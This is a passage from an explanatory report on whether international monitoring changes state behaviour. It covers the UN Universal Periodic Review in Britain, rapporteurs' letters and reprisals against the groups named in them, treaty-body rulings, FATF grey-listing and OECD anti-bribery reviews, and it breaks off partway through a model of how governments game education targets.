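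Britain handles the administration of the review smoothly. The Ministry of Justice drafts the country's report, and other departments and the Cabinet clear it. Officials then meet to make sure that a department is responsible for each recommendation, and meet again before the progress report halfway to the next review. The process also brings ministries together with campaign groups, the devolved governments and Britain's national human rights institutions.

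Lane then searched policy papers and ministers' statements in Parliament for a domestic policy that the government had justified by reference to the UPR, and found none. Ministers had mentioned the UPR 183 times in Parliament, but all except seven mentions concerned other countries' reviews. The search would miss private influence and any bad ideas that officials dropped because a review was approaching. But the same kind of search easily turns up policies that cite the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child, so Lane thinks any real influence from the UPR should have left some evidence. Lane's result fits Carraro's finding that governments inclined to improve get more from the treaty bodies. Scotland is a partial exception, since its government has used the results of UN reviews as a basis for its human rights strategy.

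Lane's book includes an assessment by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's official watchdog, of progress in 36 areas of human rights. Lane matched these areas to the recommendations from the 2017 review.

| Progress | Areas |
|---|---|
| Sustained | 0 |
| Moderate | 2 |
| Limited | 17 |
| None | 8 |
| Things got worse | 9 |

A scorer who treated limited progress as partial implementation, much as UPR Info does when a government has taken some action, could credit Britain with action in 19 of the 36 areas, or just over half. The same record can therefore support a headline very like UPR Info's 48% or a much gloomier one. (Neither would show what the review caused.)

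Parliament has made little use of the UPR, although about a fifth of the recommendations to Britain would normally need its approval because they call for a new law or treaty ratification. Lane found only four parliamentary committees that had referred to the process. The committee that specialises in human rights did not question the government about its handling of the UPR until 2024, sixteen years after Britain's first review. Lane suggests that states should make their recommendations specific and also think about who inside the country under review might want to use them.

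British judges have used the UPR, but mostly the reviews of other countries. When somebody challenges removal from Britain, a court may have to decide how dangerous the person's home country is, and judges have drawn on that country's review as evidence. A review can therefore affect whether Britain sends a person back, even if the government under review has changed nothing.

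## What letters, visits and rulings by independent experts change

At its UPR, a government may hear that it should improve its prisons, while a special rapporteur may write to ask why it is holding one named prisoner. Freeing one person is much easier than reforming a prison service, so letters ought to get quicker results. But the government also learns from the letter who has been in touch with the UN, and some governments punish people for that.

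### Letters and replies

In 2024 the special procedures sent 665 letters to 124 states and to 145 companies and other non-state actors. The letters concerned 1,265 people, according to the UN Human Rights Council, and several experts jointly wrote nine out of ten of them. The experts received 349 replies to these letters before the end of the year, 308 of them substantive. The rest were presumably little more than acknowledgements, which the UN stopped counting in its response rate in 2019. Another 114 replies answered letters from earlier years, so some of the governments that appear not to have replied in the 2024 figures are just slow to do so.

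A government's reply to a letter belongs on the lowest of the four levels of effect, and the response rate could overstate or understate the effect on the higher levels. A government may send a long, substantive reply saying that the arrest was lawful or that an investigation is under way, and still keep the prisoner in detention. Or it may ignore the letter and quietly release him a month later.

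ISHR's *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts* gives 2025 figures for selected states. Fifteen states received ten or more letters that year. The United States and Israel received the most and sent no substantive replies. Pakistan, Thailand and India, all members of the Human Rights Council in 2026, sent few or none. Chayes and Chayes argue that governments often lack the means to comply, but this is hard to apply here, since the US State Department is clearly able to answer letters.

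### What happened to the people in the letters

Spannagel's *Do UN Communications Make a Difference for Human Rights Defenders?* examined a random sample of the cases that the Special Rapporteur on human rights defenders had raised between 2004 and 2015. (A defender is anyone who works for human rights, such as a lawyer, a journalist or a trade unionist.) Spannagel asked advocates who had worked on these cases whether the UN's intervention had made a difference. Their answers suggested that it had very often helped to protect the person concerned.

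Spannagel then ran a regression on almost 500 cases to see which tended to improve. Cases involving businesses showed no substantial improvement in the medium term. Whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship made no direct difference, but it affected how well other factors predicted the outcome, including earlier violations, dependence on aid and an approaching UPR. The UPR's role fits the lottery study's finding that governments free more opponents in review years.

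Defenders who featured in several letters were very unlikely to see their situation improve. The later letters nearly always concerned new violations rather than the original one, so a government was targeting these people repeatedly. Such a government has probably already decided that targeting them is worth the international criticism.

All of the 500 or so defenders had the UN's attention, so the regression cannot show how they would have fared without it. The study relies on the advocates to judge that. They know their cases in far more detail than a dataset could record, and some may have seen an official change position after the letter arrived. But many had probably asked for the letter themselves, which may make them more inclined to believe it helped. Spannagel also leaves open whether the people whose situation improved could go back to their work. A lawyer who leaves prison and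 gives up human rights cases is better off than before, but the government that imprisoned her may still have achieved what it wanted.

### Visits by invitation

Experts can see things on a visit that they would not learn through letters, but many governments keep them away. By the end of 2024, 91 countries had gone five years without a visit, and 80 of them had received at least one request. ISHR found that by March 2026 China had 21 requests awaiting confirmation. Pakistan had 12 and had hosted no expert since 2012. Worldwide, the rapporteur on torture was waiting for answers to 40 requests and the working group on disappearances for 38. Colombia, by contrast, had hosted nine visits in five years.

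The selection problem is therefore especially bad for the experts' visits. The UN human rights office reports larger numbers for its own paid staff. In UN Transcripts' *Launch of the UN Human Rights Report 2025* (2026), the office said that more than 2,000 visits to places of detention had led to the release of over 4,900 people held unlawfully. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was more careful, saying that the office had "contributed" to the releases. He also said that nearly 140 legal and policy reforms were not the office's doing, although it had certainly influenced them.

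Some visits probably lead directly to prisoners being released. If an inspector asks to see the court order for each prisoner and the warden cannot find one, the warden has an obvious reason to let that prisoner go. Staff who live in the country can come back the next month and check, which a special rapporteur usually cannot do.

### Reprisals against the groups that complain

The Algerian government banned one of the country's oldest human rights groups, the Algerian League for the Defence of Human Rights, for giving the UN special procedures "false information". The case appears in *The Backlash Against Civil Society Participation in International Organizations* (Steinert and Smidt, 2025), the first systematic study of what happens to groups that complain. foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank, describes similar cases. Saudi activists went to prison on the same accusation. In Belarus,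 members of the human rights group Viasna faced raids, arrests and criminal charges after they worked more closely with the UN.

Steinert and Smidt think this behaviour is rational. A government that has received a letter wants fewer of them. Freeing the person concerned may encourage others to contact the UN, while punishing whoever complained may deter them. The letters make punishment easy because they normally name the alleged victims and any groups that spoke up for them. The UN also has little capacity to check on those people afterwards.

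To test this, Steinert and Smidt counted the letters each government received between 2010 and 2021, leaving out letters about draft laws and letters from experts who cover a single country. They then looked at two outcomes a year later. The first was how severely the government repressed civil society groups, as scored by country specialists. The second was whether the UN Secretary-General, in an annual report on the subject, accused the government of reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN.

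| Evidence | What changed | By how much, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Countries worldwide, one more letter | Repression of civil society groups | 6.5% worse |
| Countries worldwide, one more letter | UN accusation of reprisals (yes or no) | 24.3% more likely |
| 66 groups in 15 countries, after a letter named them | Relations with the government | 95% worse |
| 70 groups in India, after a letter named them | Press reports of repression | 47% more likely |

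A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If countries' scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 6.5% of a standard deviation would move a country from the middle of the ranking to a point where about 53% of countries were less repressive. That is a small change for one letter, but some governments receive dozens. The accusation of reprisals is a yes-or-no measure, so its standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, and 24.3% of a standard deviation is at most about 12 percentage points.

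Neither estimate can hold for large numbers of letters. At 12 points each, nine more letters would push any country's chance of an accusation above 100%. The study also estimates that one letter increases the repression of civil society about six times as much as the outbreak of an armed conflict does, which is odd. This is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size, but it doesn't refute the study, because war is a control variable and the model was not designed to estimate its effect well.

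The effect appeared in democracies as well as in autocracies.

### What turnover among the experts can show

Activists complain more when repression worsens, so letters and repression could rise together even if letters did no harm. The link remained after Steinert and Smidt adjusted for each country's fixed characteristics and past repression. They also found that governments with a more repressive past received, if anything, slightly fewer letters. UN staff told them that the risk of reprisals is an important factor in deciding whether to write.

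Their preferred estimate relies on instrumental variables. New rapporteurs have to learn the job, and they send fewer letters while they do. At the end of March 2026, for example, the Council appointed 17 new experts, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026), which is about a fifth of the total. In a year like that, governments should receive fewer letters for a reason that has nothing to do with how they behave. Steinert and Smidt also used the total number of experts, since more experts send more letters. Without the control variables, the method has two steps:

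$$C_{it}=a_i+\pi_1N_t+\pi_2M_t+u_{it}$$

$$R_{i,t+1}=b_i+\beta\hat{C}_{it}+e_{i,t+1}$$

Here $C_{it}$ is the number of letters to country $i$ in year $t$, $N_t$ is the number of new experts, and $M_t$ is the total number of experts. The first equation predicts the number of letters, and the second tests whether repression $R$ is higher the year after a high predicted number of letters $\hat{C}$. The terms $a_i$ and $b_i$ allow for lasting differences between countries, and $u$ and $e$ are the unexplained variation.

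$N$ and $M$ have no subscript $i$ because they are the same for every country. A worldwide dataset covering twelve years therefore contains only twelve values of each, and anything else that changed worldwide over those years could produce a false result. Suppose the number of experts grows by ten and each extra expert adds 0.2 letters per country a year, so every government receives two more letters a year. Suppose also that governments copy one another's laws against foreign-funded campaign groups, and that this raises repression everywhere by 13% of a standard deviation. Dividing 13 by 2 would give an estimate that each letter raises repression by 6.5% of a standard deviation, even if the letters had caused no repression.

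Researchers usually account for worldwide changes by adding a term for each year, as Schmidt did in his study of the UPR. That isn't possible here because the year terms would absorb $N$ and $M$ completely, leaving nothing to predict letters with. Turnover rises and falls, so it is less easily confused with a steady trend, but with only twelve years of data, one or two unusual years could create a coincidence. The pandemic is an obvious worry because many governments restricted public gatherings in 2020 and 2021.

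The two instruments predict letters well, with a test statistic of 28 against a usual minimum of 10, but they must also affect repression only through letters. Steinert and Smidt allowed for the possibility that new experts make fewer visits. But experts also issue press releases (389 in 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Council), and new experts may well issue fewer. The estimated effect of letters would then include governments' angry reactions to press releases.

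Accusations are also an imperfect measure of reprisals. An experienced expert who writes more letters probably hears about more reprisals and reports them to the Secretary-General's office, so accusations could increase even if reprisals don't.

A better version of the design would use differences in which experts write to each government. A change of rapporteur on freedom of assembly, for example, should affect a country that gets most of its letters from that rapporteur more than one that gets most of its letters from the expert on housing. Researchers could then compare countries within the same year, so a worldwide trend would no longer distort the results.

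### Asking the groups themselves

The survey and the Indian data give more direct evidence about the people who bear the risk. Steinert and Smidt randomly chose 15 countries from those that had received more than 40 letters, including Bahrain, Brazil, Kenya, Spain and Turkey. They tried to reach all 485 groups named in the letters, and 66 took part. When asked directly, many said their relationship with the government had worsened after the complaint, and very few said it had improved. Several thought the government had become somewhat more repressive towards society, and none thought it had become less so.

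The deterioration of 95% of a standard deviation comes from the groups' own ratings of their relations with the government in each past year. It relies on the same instruments as before, so it has the same weakness. The change was not statistically significant in two of the simpler models. The estimate could be too high because a group that is now in trouble may remember earlier years as better than they were. It could also be too low because some groups no longer existed when the researchers tried to contact them, and a government may have shut some of them down. Groups that a letter had named longer ago reported better relations, which suggests that the damage may fade.

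About 40 of the 66 groups said they had filed a complaint, while 19 said they had not, even though a UN letter mentioned them. The results were much the same when Steinert and Smidt looked only at the groups that said they had filed one.

In India, the researchers searched newspapers for reports of repression against all 70 groups that UN letters mentioned between 2010 and 2022. In one report, from August 2017, police took Medha Patkar, an activist with the Narmada Bachao Andolan, into custody with five associates. Such reports were more common after a letter had named the group. But a letter may name a group because the police have just raided it, so the researchers checked month by month the 27 cases in which the letter and the repression came in the same year. Repression was still more common in the months after the letter.

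The Indian government was cracking down on civil society for much of this period, especially after the 2014 election, which could exaggerate the result. For example, every group's yearly risk of repression might have been 5% up to 2013 and 15% from 2014, whether or not a letter named it. A group first named in 2016 would then have an average risk of 8% in the six years before and 15% afterwards, and the letter would seem to have nearly doubled the risk. Steinert and Smidt adjusted for harassment of journalists in India, which should follow part of this trend but perhaps not all. Newspapers may also pay more attention to a group once the UN has mentioned it.

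None of these studies is very convincing about cause and effect on its own. Together they are harder to dismiss, because a worldwide trend doesn't explain why groups blame the complaint when asked, and extra press coverage in India doesn't affect survey answers. Letters probably lead to some reprisals, but nobody can yet say how many.

### Rulings on petitions

*Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies* (Schoner 2023) studies rulings instead of letters and finds a more hopeful result. It examines the Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant has 173 members, and since 1966 people have filed over 3,000 petitions against the members that accept them. The Committee can declare a petition inadmissible, find a violation or find no violation, and it takes four years on average to decide.

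Schoner looked at repressive governments, which many earlier studies had left out. After the Committee found a violation, these governments showed more respect for the rights that protect people from bodily harm. The improvement was immediate but brief, and it came mainly from petitions in which a civil society organisation represented the victim. Steinert and Smidt cite a 2024 publication by Schoner to support the claim that complaints improve human rights more when civil society supports them.

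She attributes this to publicity. Campaign groups routinely accuse repressive governments, but a ruling from a committee of independent experts is rarer and harder to dismiss, and it comes with one person's story. Somebody still has to tell newspapers about the ruling, and the group that argued the case is well placed to do so.

Schoner's comparison between stages helps test whether petitions came from countries that were already about to improve. If they did, one might expect to see improvement after people filed petitions, or after rulings that found no violation. Schoner found neither. The four-year wait for a ruling also helps, because a government's conduct this year has little to do with when a case from 2019 reaches the front of the queue in Geneva.

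Some selection bias remains. Schoner found in other work that a government's decision to accept petitions depends on its trade with the European Union and on the political difficulty it expects at home because of institutional constraints on its leaders. Governments that accept petitions therefore differ from those that refuse, and her result may not hold for the latter. A country where a campaign group can represent a torture victim before the UN also tolerates such groups to some extent, so their presence could be a sign of a more responsive government rather than the cause of its response.

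### How both results can be true

| | Letters (Steinert and Smidt) | Rulings (Schoner) |
|---|---|---|
| Governments covered | Worldwide | Repressive ones that accept petitions |
| What the UN publishes | An allegation, after 60 days | A finding, about four years after the petition |
| Outcome | Repression of civil society groups | Torture and other bodily harm |
| Who is affected | Groups that speak up | Anyone at risk in custody |

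A single government could easily produce both results. In a hypothetical country, the police torture 1,000 people a year and 40 human rights groups are active. After an embarrassing case at the UN, the interior minister wants to avoid another. He orders the police to be careful, and the number of people tortured falls to 900 a year. He also cancels the licences of the four groups that helped with the case. The country's score for torture improves, and its score for civil society gets worse.

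This might help explain why the improvement after a ruling is short-lived. Once the groups that publicise rulings have closed, the police have less reason to be careful. But Steinert and Smidt point out that the number of UN letters has grown over time in most countries, so governments do not seem to be silencing complainants altogether.

Spannagel's findings are harder to reconcile with Steinert and Smidt's, because both studies concern letters about activists. But Spannagel looked at the activists themselves, while Steinert and Smidt looked mostly at their organisations. A government can release a well-known lawyer and then freeze her organisation's bank account.

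Steinert and Smidt conclude that the UN should normally leave victims' names out of its published letters. At present it withholds names only in exceptional cases. But a rapporteur cannot demand a prisoner's release without saying who he is. Publicity may be worth the risk for somebody already in a cell, since the government knows his name. It is much more dangerous for a relative or a small local group that the authorities haven't noticed.

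ISHR's *Intimidation and its Impact* (2020) describes some activists who stay away from the UN so that they can continue other work, and others who seek its attention because they think it protects them. If the people with most to fear never complain, studies of complainants will understate the danger.

### Pressure on the experts

Governments also put pressure on the experts. In 2024 some experts faced insults from state representatives and hostile media campaigns, and a few of the attacks publicly involved their families. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory. In UN News' *From ‘media deserts’ to the invisibility of women* (2026), Türk defends rapporteurs by saying that they "address, by their nature, sensitive and often divisive issues". CIVICUS's *Independent Special Procedures under attack amid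 reprisals, sanctions, and de-funding* argues that such measures also weaken the local groups that have supplied the experts with information. An unpaid expert with a career elsewhere has a lot to lose from sanctions, and future candidates may take that into account.

Funding shortages have so far affected many more of the experts than sanctions have. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* records that in 2025 the UN cut each expert's funded visits from two a year to one and the sessions of several working groups by a third or more. By October 2025 the working group on disappearances had about 8,000 cases waiting.

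Fewer experts may soon report to the General Assembly in New York as well. ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) describes a plan to cut the number who report by three to five each year, or 9 to 15 over three years. The Assembly received 48 such reports in 2024. It never formally adopted the plan, but states are making similar proposals. In its *Letter to UN Member States on Special Procedures reporting* (2026), ISHR asks that any savings from such cuts pay for the experts' other work.

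Petitioners face longer waits. The treaty bodies held 103 sessions in 2025, down from 145 the year before, and for the first time the Committee against Torture cancelled a session for lack of money. OHCHR (2025), the UN human rights office, counted 1,530 petitions pending at the end of June that year, after the committees had decided 210 in six months. At that pace they would need more than three and a half years to clear the queue, even if nobody filed another petition. If a ruling takes that long, anything a government improves afterwards comes too late for many victims.

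Steinert and Smidt want the UN to track what happens to people after they complain, much as a national witness protection programme would. That would need staff, but the UN human rights office ended the contracts of about 300 people, or 15% of its workforce, in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026), the General Assembly changed a budget rule on 30 June 2026 to ease the UN's cash shortage, but severe funding problems remain.

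The cuts could at least help researchers study visits. The working group on disappearances had to cancel a visit to South Korea arranged for June 2025. South Korea was willing to let the experts in, so its later conduct would make a fair comparison with that of governments whose visits went ahead. With enough such cancellations, researchers could begin to separate the effect of a visit from the effect of being the sort of government that agrees to one.

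## The conditions under which monitoring works

Letters from UN experts seem to help some prisoners while endangering some of the groups that speak up for them, and rulings on petitions reduce torture for a while. An activist deciding whether to write to Geneva, or a government designing a new body, needs to know what the successful cases have in common, and an average of these results is little help with that. Researchers have mostly looked at who criticises, who in the country listens, and whether anyone imposes consequences for the finding. A few have also asked whether reviewing governments affects companies, and what officials neglect while they improve what the monitors measure.

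### Friends and rivals

Tunisia had its first Universal Periodic Review (UPR) in 2008, less than three years before an uprising drove out its president. Of the 64 governments that spoke, more than 50 used their time to congratulate Tunisia on its human rights record. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called the country a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided torture and free expression in its remarks.

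Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, use this review to illustrate how politics shapes the UPR, but they don't think politics makes it useless. A state can easily dismiss criticism from a rival, as Terman also argues in her later work. A friendly state has good reasons to keep quiet, so if it criticises anyway, the target learns that it cares enough about the issue to risk some ill feeling.

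Terman and Voeten tested this on 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the UPR, grading each by how much action it called for. Governments accepted 96% of those that contained praise or called for almost nothing, 84% of those that called for something general, and 56% of those that called for a change in behaviour. To measure how close two countries were, they compared the countries' votes in the UN General Assembly and checked for military alliances, arms sales and aid between them.

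Countries made milder recommendations to their friends. Moving one standard deviation closer in voting lowered the average severity of a country's recommendations by 0.13 on a scale from 1 to 3, and a military alliance lowered it by about 0.04. Friends are also more likely to make recommendations in the first place, and one country made a recommendation to the other in only a quarter of the possible pairs. The model therefore estimated which countries would make recommendations before estimating how severe those recommendations would be.

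When friends did make demands, governments were more likely to accept them. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations on the same subject and of the same severity, allowing for lasting differences between countries. For each standard deviation of closeness in voting, governments were 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, or 8 points for the most demanding ones. They were also about 5 points more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers. Aid made a difference in only some versions of the analysis, and alliances made none after accounting for voting.

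In UPR Info's count, governments acted much more often on recommendations they had accepted than on those they had only noted. If acceptance were the whole reason for this gap, which it surely isn't, six more acceptances per hundred recommendations would lead governments to act on about two more. Terman and Voeten say that their data cannot show whether the UPR changes what governments do at home.

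The recommendations from friends and rivals were also probably not equivalent. The severity scale has only three levels and is based largely on the verb, so "abolish the law" gets the same score whether the government wants to keep the law or is already drafting its repeal. Speaking time is short, so the state under review has a reason to recruit friends to fill it, and a friendly delegation can ask beforehand what would be welcome. Some of the 6 points may therefore come from friends asking for easier things. But friends also ask for difficult things, and military allies made 1,454 of the most demanding recommendations.

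*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (Terman and Byun, 2021) found that states at the UPR tend to criticise rivals on sensitive matters that threaten a regime's power or legitimacy, and to raise safer ones with friends. Terman and Voeten's figures give some idea of which subjects governments consider safe. Among the most demanding recommendations, governments were 16 points more likely to accept those about women, children and trafficking than those in the comparison group. They were 5 points less likely to accept those about physical safety, including torture, and at least 12 points less likely to accept those about migration.

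According to these findings, the states whose criticism a ruler would take seriously tend not to raise the abuses that keep him in power, and the states that do raise them are easy for him to ignore. North Korea also takes part in the UPR, criticising countries it is politically distant from and praising its friends.

Independent experts belong to neither group. A government finds it harder to dismiss them as enemies, although some try, but it also has no alliance with them to protect. Their best chance of influencing it may be to produce findings that a friendly government can repeat in private or at the next review.

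### Powerful critics and independent ones

*New Evidence that Naming and Shaming Influences State Human Rights Practices* (Zhou, Kiyani and Crabtree, 2024) used automatic text analysis to measure how strongly Amnesty International and the US State Department criticised each state in their human rights reports. Both publish on almost every country. Criticism by the State Department was associated with better human rights practices, while Amnesty's seemed to make no difference.

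An obvious explanation is that the United States has leverage Amnesty lacks, since it can withhold weapons or a meeting with the president. This would fit Murdie and Davis's finding that campaign groups need pressure from third parties. But the result is a correlation, and it may partly reflect how repression is measured. Researchers build most scales of repression partly from the State Department's own reports. If its staff write an unusually harsh report one year and an ordinary one the next, the scales could show an improvement after the criticism even if the state's behaviour hasn't changed. A test using outcomes from another source, such as prison records, would be more convincing.

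The US government's reporting has also changed since then. Amnesty International USA's *U.S. State Department's Human Rights Report Puts Politics Above Human Rights* (2025) accused the Trump administration of documenting abuses selectively and of removing whole sections for certain countries, including those on discrimination against LGBTQ+ people. If a powerful state's reports work because other governments fear what that state may do next, omitting a section may reassure those governments.

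Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues asked climate negotiators about naming and shaming under the Paris Agreement. The negotiators, however, thought criticism from non-governmental organisations would be more effective than criticism from other governments, according to KPBS (2023), a public radio station in San Diego.

This contradicts Zhou and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. One relates criticism to recorded conduct, while the other reports the expectations of people who may not want other governments to criticise them. The studies also cover different subjects, emissions and torture. Almost every government that might criticise another's emissions has emissions of its own to explain, so a campaign group may have more standing to criticise. The group has just as much standing on torture, but the officials responsible may not care about that.

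### Who is listening at home

In *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, Hendrix and Wong (2012) found that criticism was associated with improved human rights in autocracies, but with no change or worsening in democracies and in hybrid regimes, which mix elections with authoritarian rule. They measured criticism using reports in the Western press and Amnesty's urgent actions, which are public appeals on behalf of individuals at risk. Their findings are nearly the reverse of what the argument made by Simmons and others implies. If monitoring works through voters, courts and campaigners, as they argue, it should work best where these are free to act.

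Their explanation is that foreign criticism reveals more under a dictatorship. In a country with an opposition and a fairly free press, newspapers have usually reported an abuse before Amnesty does, and the government has already weighed the damage the scandal will do and decided to accept it. Under a dictatorship, nobody at home can publish the story, so foreign criticism brings out information the ruler had been able to suppress and gives him a new reason to respond.

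A more mundane explanation is that autocracies have more room to improve. A democracy that already scores 8, the top of the scale, can only stay there or fall. Amnesty may also issue more appeals in unusually bad years, after which a country would tend to return to its normal level anyway. Hendrix and Wong found similar results on a separate scale for civil liberties, but that scale also has a ceiling. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the appeals, which concern individuals, and the scores, which cover whole countries.

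Hendrix and Wong's result may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found no effect from Amnesty's criticism. If that criticism goes with improvement in autocracies and deterioration elsewhere, the two could cancel out in a worldwide average. The lottery study of the UPR is consistent with Hendrix and Wong's result, since the governments that released more opponents were those with weak courts. Hafner-Burton found that democracies did no better than other countries after criticism, but her study and Hendrix and Wong's used some of the same press data, so they are not fully independent tests.

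The climate negotiators, by contrast, expected shaming under the Paris Agreement to work best in countries with strong political institutions and a public that worries about the climate. According to KPBS, they also thought the countries with the most at stake would be the most likely to respond. In a companion study described by UC San Diego, Dannenberg and colleagues asked about trade measures against countries that fall short. Respondents from rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to see these measures as legitimate and useful. Respondents elsewhere saw them as less effective and as more of a risk to cooperation. If the negotiators are right, shaming will have the least effect in the countries where stronger measures are hardest to agree on.

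Experiments with the American public support part of their view. Criticism from abroad made Americans more favourable to complying with the Paris Agreement, so voters can pass the pressure on to their government. It worked better against countries that had partly complied than against those that had complied fully or not at all. These partly compliant countries could weaken the criticism with a clever reply. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from others. This fits poorly with *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, according to which friends are the most effective critics, although a friend may still have more influence over a foreign minister than over the public.

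Distinguishing abuses of power from failures to keep popular promises could reconcile these results. Voters who want lower emissions can use a foreign critic's report against their own government, but voters who approve of harsh policing will not, and in a democracy their approval matters. The strength of a country's institutions would then matter less than what its voters already want. Nobody seems to have tested this directly across both subjects.

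### When banks and lenders act on a finding

The most dramatic change researchers have linked to a non-binding body concerns terrorist financing. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of governments that the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes standards, sends teams to check whether countries meet them, and publishes lists of those that fall short. Its members can call for countermeasures against the worst, which in practice has meant Iran and North Korea. Most of the others go on a "grey list" of countries that have promised to improve, which carries no formal penalty.

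Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks penalise listed countries. She explained the process in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. Regulators require banks to know who their customers are and to check the risky ones more closely. They fine banks that don't, and these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. The rules let banks decide which customers are risky, and the FATF list gives them a criterion that is easy to put into a computer model. Payments from listed countries then get more checks, take longer and cost more, and some foreign banks stop dealing with those countries altogether.

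Pressure for reform then comes from inside the listed country. Banks usually lobby against regulation, but now they have a reason to ask for it because their customers are suffering. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad pushed for reform after transfers became more expensive. Turkey also changed its policy, but the FATF had threatened to suspend its membership as well, so its case is a poor test of the effect of listing alone.

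In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. Many passed laws after the attacks of 11 September, but these had large gaps. By 2009, only about 20 countries had strong laws. The current listing system began in February 2010, and by around 2015 more than 100 countries had strong laws. Morse found that listing had significantly increased the number. The timing fits this finding, though governments also had other reasons to worry about terrorism in those years.

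Researchers disagree about whether FATF listing costs a country money. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) reviews the conflicting results and cites Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), who re-examined Morse's estimate that listing cut lending by foreign banks by about 14%. Missing data on other variables had reduced Morse's sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When Case-Ruchala and Nance restored all 47 and added 88 countries that the FATF had never listed, the estimated fall shrank to about 2% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also did not find that listing reduced foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. They point out that banks can consult dozens of other lists and buy risk profiles of individual customers.

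Lagarda and Verastegui then did their own test with newer methods. Part of the difficulty is that banks can see a listing coming, since the evaluation takes a long time, and may cut their business before it happens. A comparison of the years before and after would then miss some of the damage. They therefore looked for a sudden jump at the moment of publication:

$$F_t=\alpha+\tau L_t+g(t)+\varepsilon_t$$

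In this simplified equation, $F_t$ is the money flowing into a country, $L_t$ switches from 0 to 1 when the FATF publishes the listing, and $g(t)$ is a smooth trend that absorbs gradual changes, including the early withdrawals. The jump $\tau$ was a fall of 1.2 to 1.4% of GDP. A separate method, which used machine learning to choose control variables and averaged over the surrounding quarters, gave a fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a yearly GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million in a quarter.

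The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that trade a lot. Countries that got off the list recovered only 40 to 70% of what they had lost, perhaps because rebuilding a relationship with a foreign bank costs more than ending one. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite Collin and colleagues (2016), who used records of bank messages and found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments.

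The newer evidence makes it more likely than not that the list does real financial harm, but the list could probably have changed laws even if it did none. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the harm a "rational myth", a belief that officials act on because everybody around them shares it. One official compared the prospect of being listed to having a gun to the head. If the harm weren't real, the threat would still work until somebody found out, so whether it is real matters mainly for how long the pressure would last.

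None of this shows that terrorists or criminals find it harder to move money. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern compliance, not the amount of laundering. Some evidence suggests that practice lags behind the law. Researchers posing as customers approached banks around the world with details that should have raised suspicion, and many of the banks were willing to do business. Banks in the richest financial centres were among the worst.

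The UN's human rights criticism has sometimes led to aid cuts as well. In *The Cost of Shame*, Lebovic and Voeten (2009) found that after the UN Commission on Human Rights, the Council's predecessor, condemned a state, the World Bank and other multilateral lenders reduced their aid to it, while governments' own aid programmes, taken together, did not. Terman and Voeten explain that a condemnation showed both that a state had a bad record and that it had too few friends to block the vote. A lender could then cut its aid without angering many powerful members.

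These votes did not target governments at random, and a government isolated enough to lose one may have been about to lose aid anyway. The study also examines only changes in aid, not whether condemnation led governments to treat people better. Cuts in aid can also hurt people who had no part in the abuse.

### When the conduct belongs to companies

In all the cases so far, the monitors examine a government to change what it or its officials do. Often, though, the behaviour that matters is that of private companies, which a review of governments can influence only indirectly. The best evidence on this concerns bribery. Members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, most of them rich countries, must make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. Other members review each country's record and publish the results. The early rounds mainly covered the laws and how countries applied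 them, and a third round, which began in 2010, focused more on enforcement.

Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether this changed what companies did in Vietnam. Because managers will not admit to bribery in a survey, the study used a list experiment. Half the managers saw a list of harmless activities, such as hiring a consultant, and said how many of them their company had done, but not which. The other half saw the same list with bribery added. Averages of 1.8 and 2.1, for example, would mean that about 30% of companies had paid bribes.

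They then compared companies from countries inside and outside the convention, before and after the tougher round of reviews. An invented example shows the arithmetic. If bribery fell from 30% to 18% among companies from member countries and from 30% to 27% among the rest, the estimated effect would be

$$(18-30)-(27-30)=-9 \text{ percentage points}$$

The second bracket removes changes common to all foreign companies in Vietnam. Jensen and Malesky found that companies from member countries reduced their bribery relative to other foreign companies once the third round began.

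This is stronger evidence than a count of new laws, because it concerns what companies did in a place their home governments could not easily watch. However, it covers a single host country, and some companies may have started paying a local agent to do the bribing, which a manager might not count. The convention is also a binding treaty, and a company caught by its home prosecutors can face large fines. The peer review could not punish a government for failing to prosecute, but it seems to have made companies more afraid of penalties that already existed in law. This evidence is therefore a poor guide to reviews in countries that have no such law.

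### What the monitors count

A government can improve whatever the monitors measure by taking effort away from something else. In 2000, the UN's member states adopted what became the Millennium Development Goals, which included a target for every child to complete primary school but no such target for secondary school. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) compared enrolment in 114 countries and found that governments shifted towards primary education and away from secondary. The shift was larger where governments were less accountable to their citizens.

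A small model, simpler than theirs, shows why accountability matters. Suppose a ministry has 100 units of money to divide between primary schools, $x$, and secondary schools, $y$. Parents value both equally. The ministry gives weight $a$ to parents and weight $r$ to its international score, which depends only on primary schools. It chooses the split that maximises

$$a(\ln x+\ln y)+r\ln x$$

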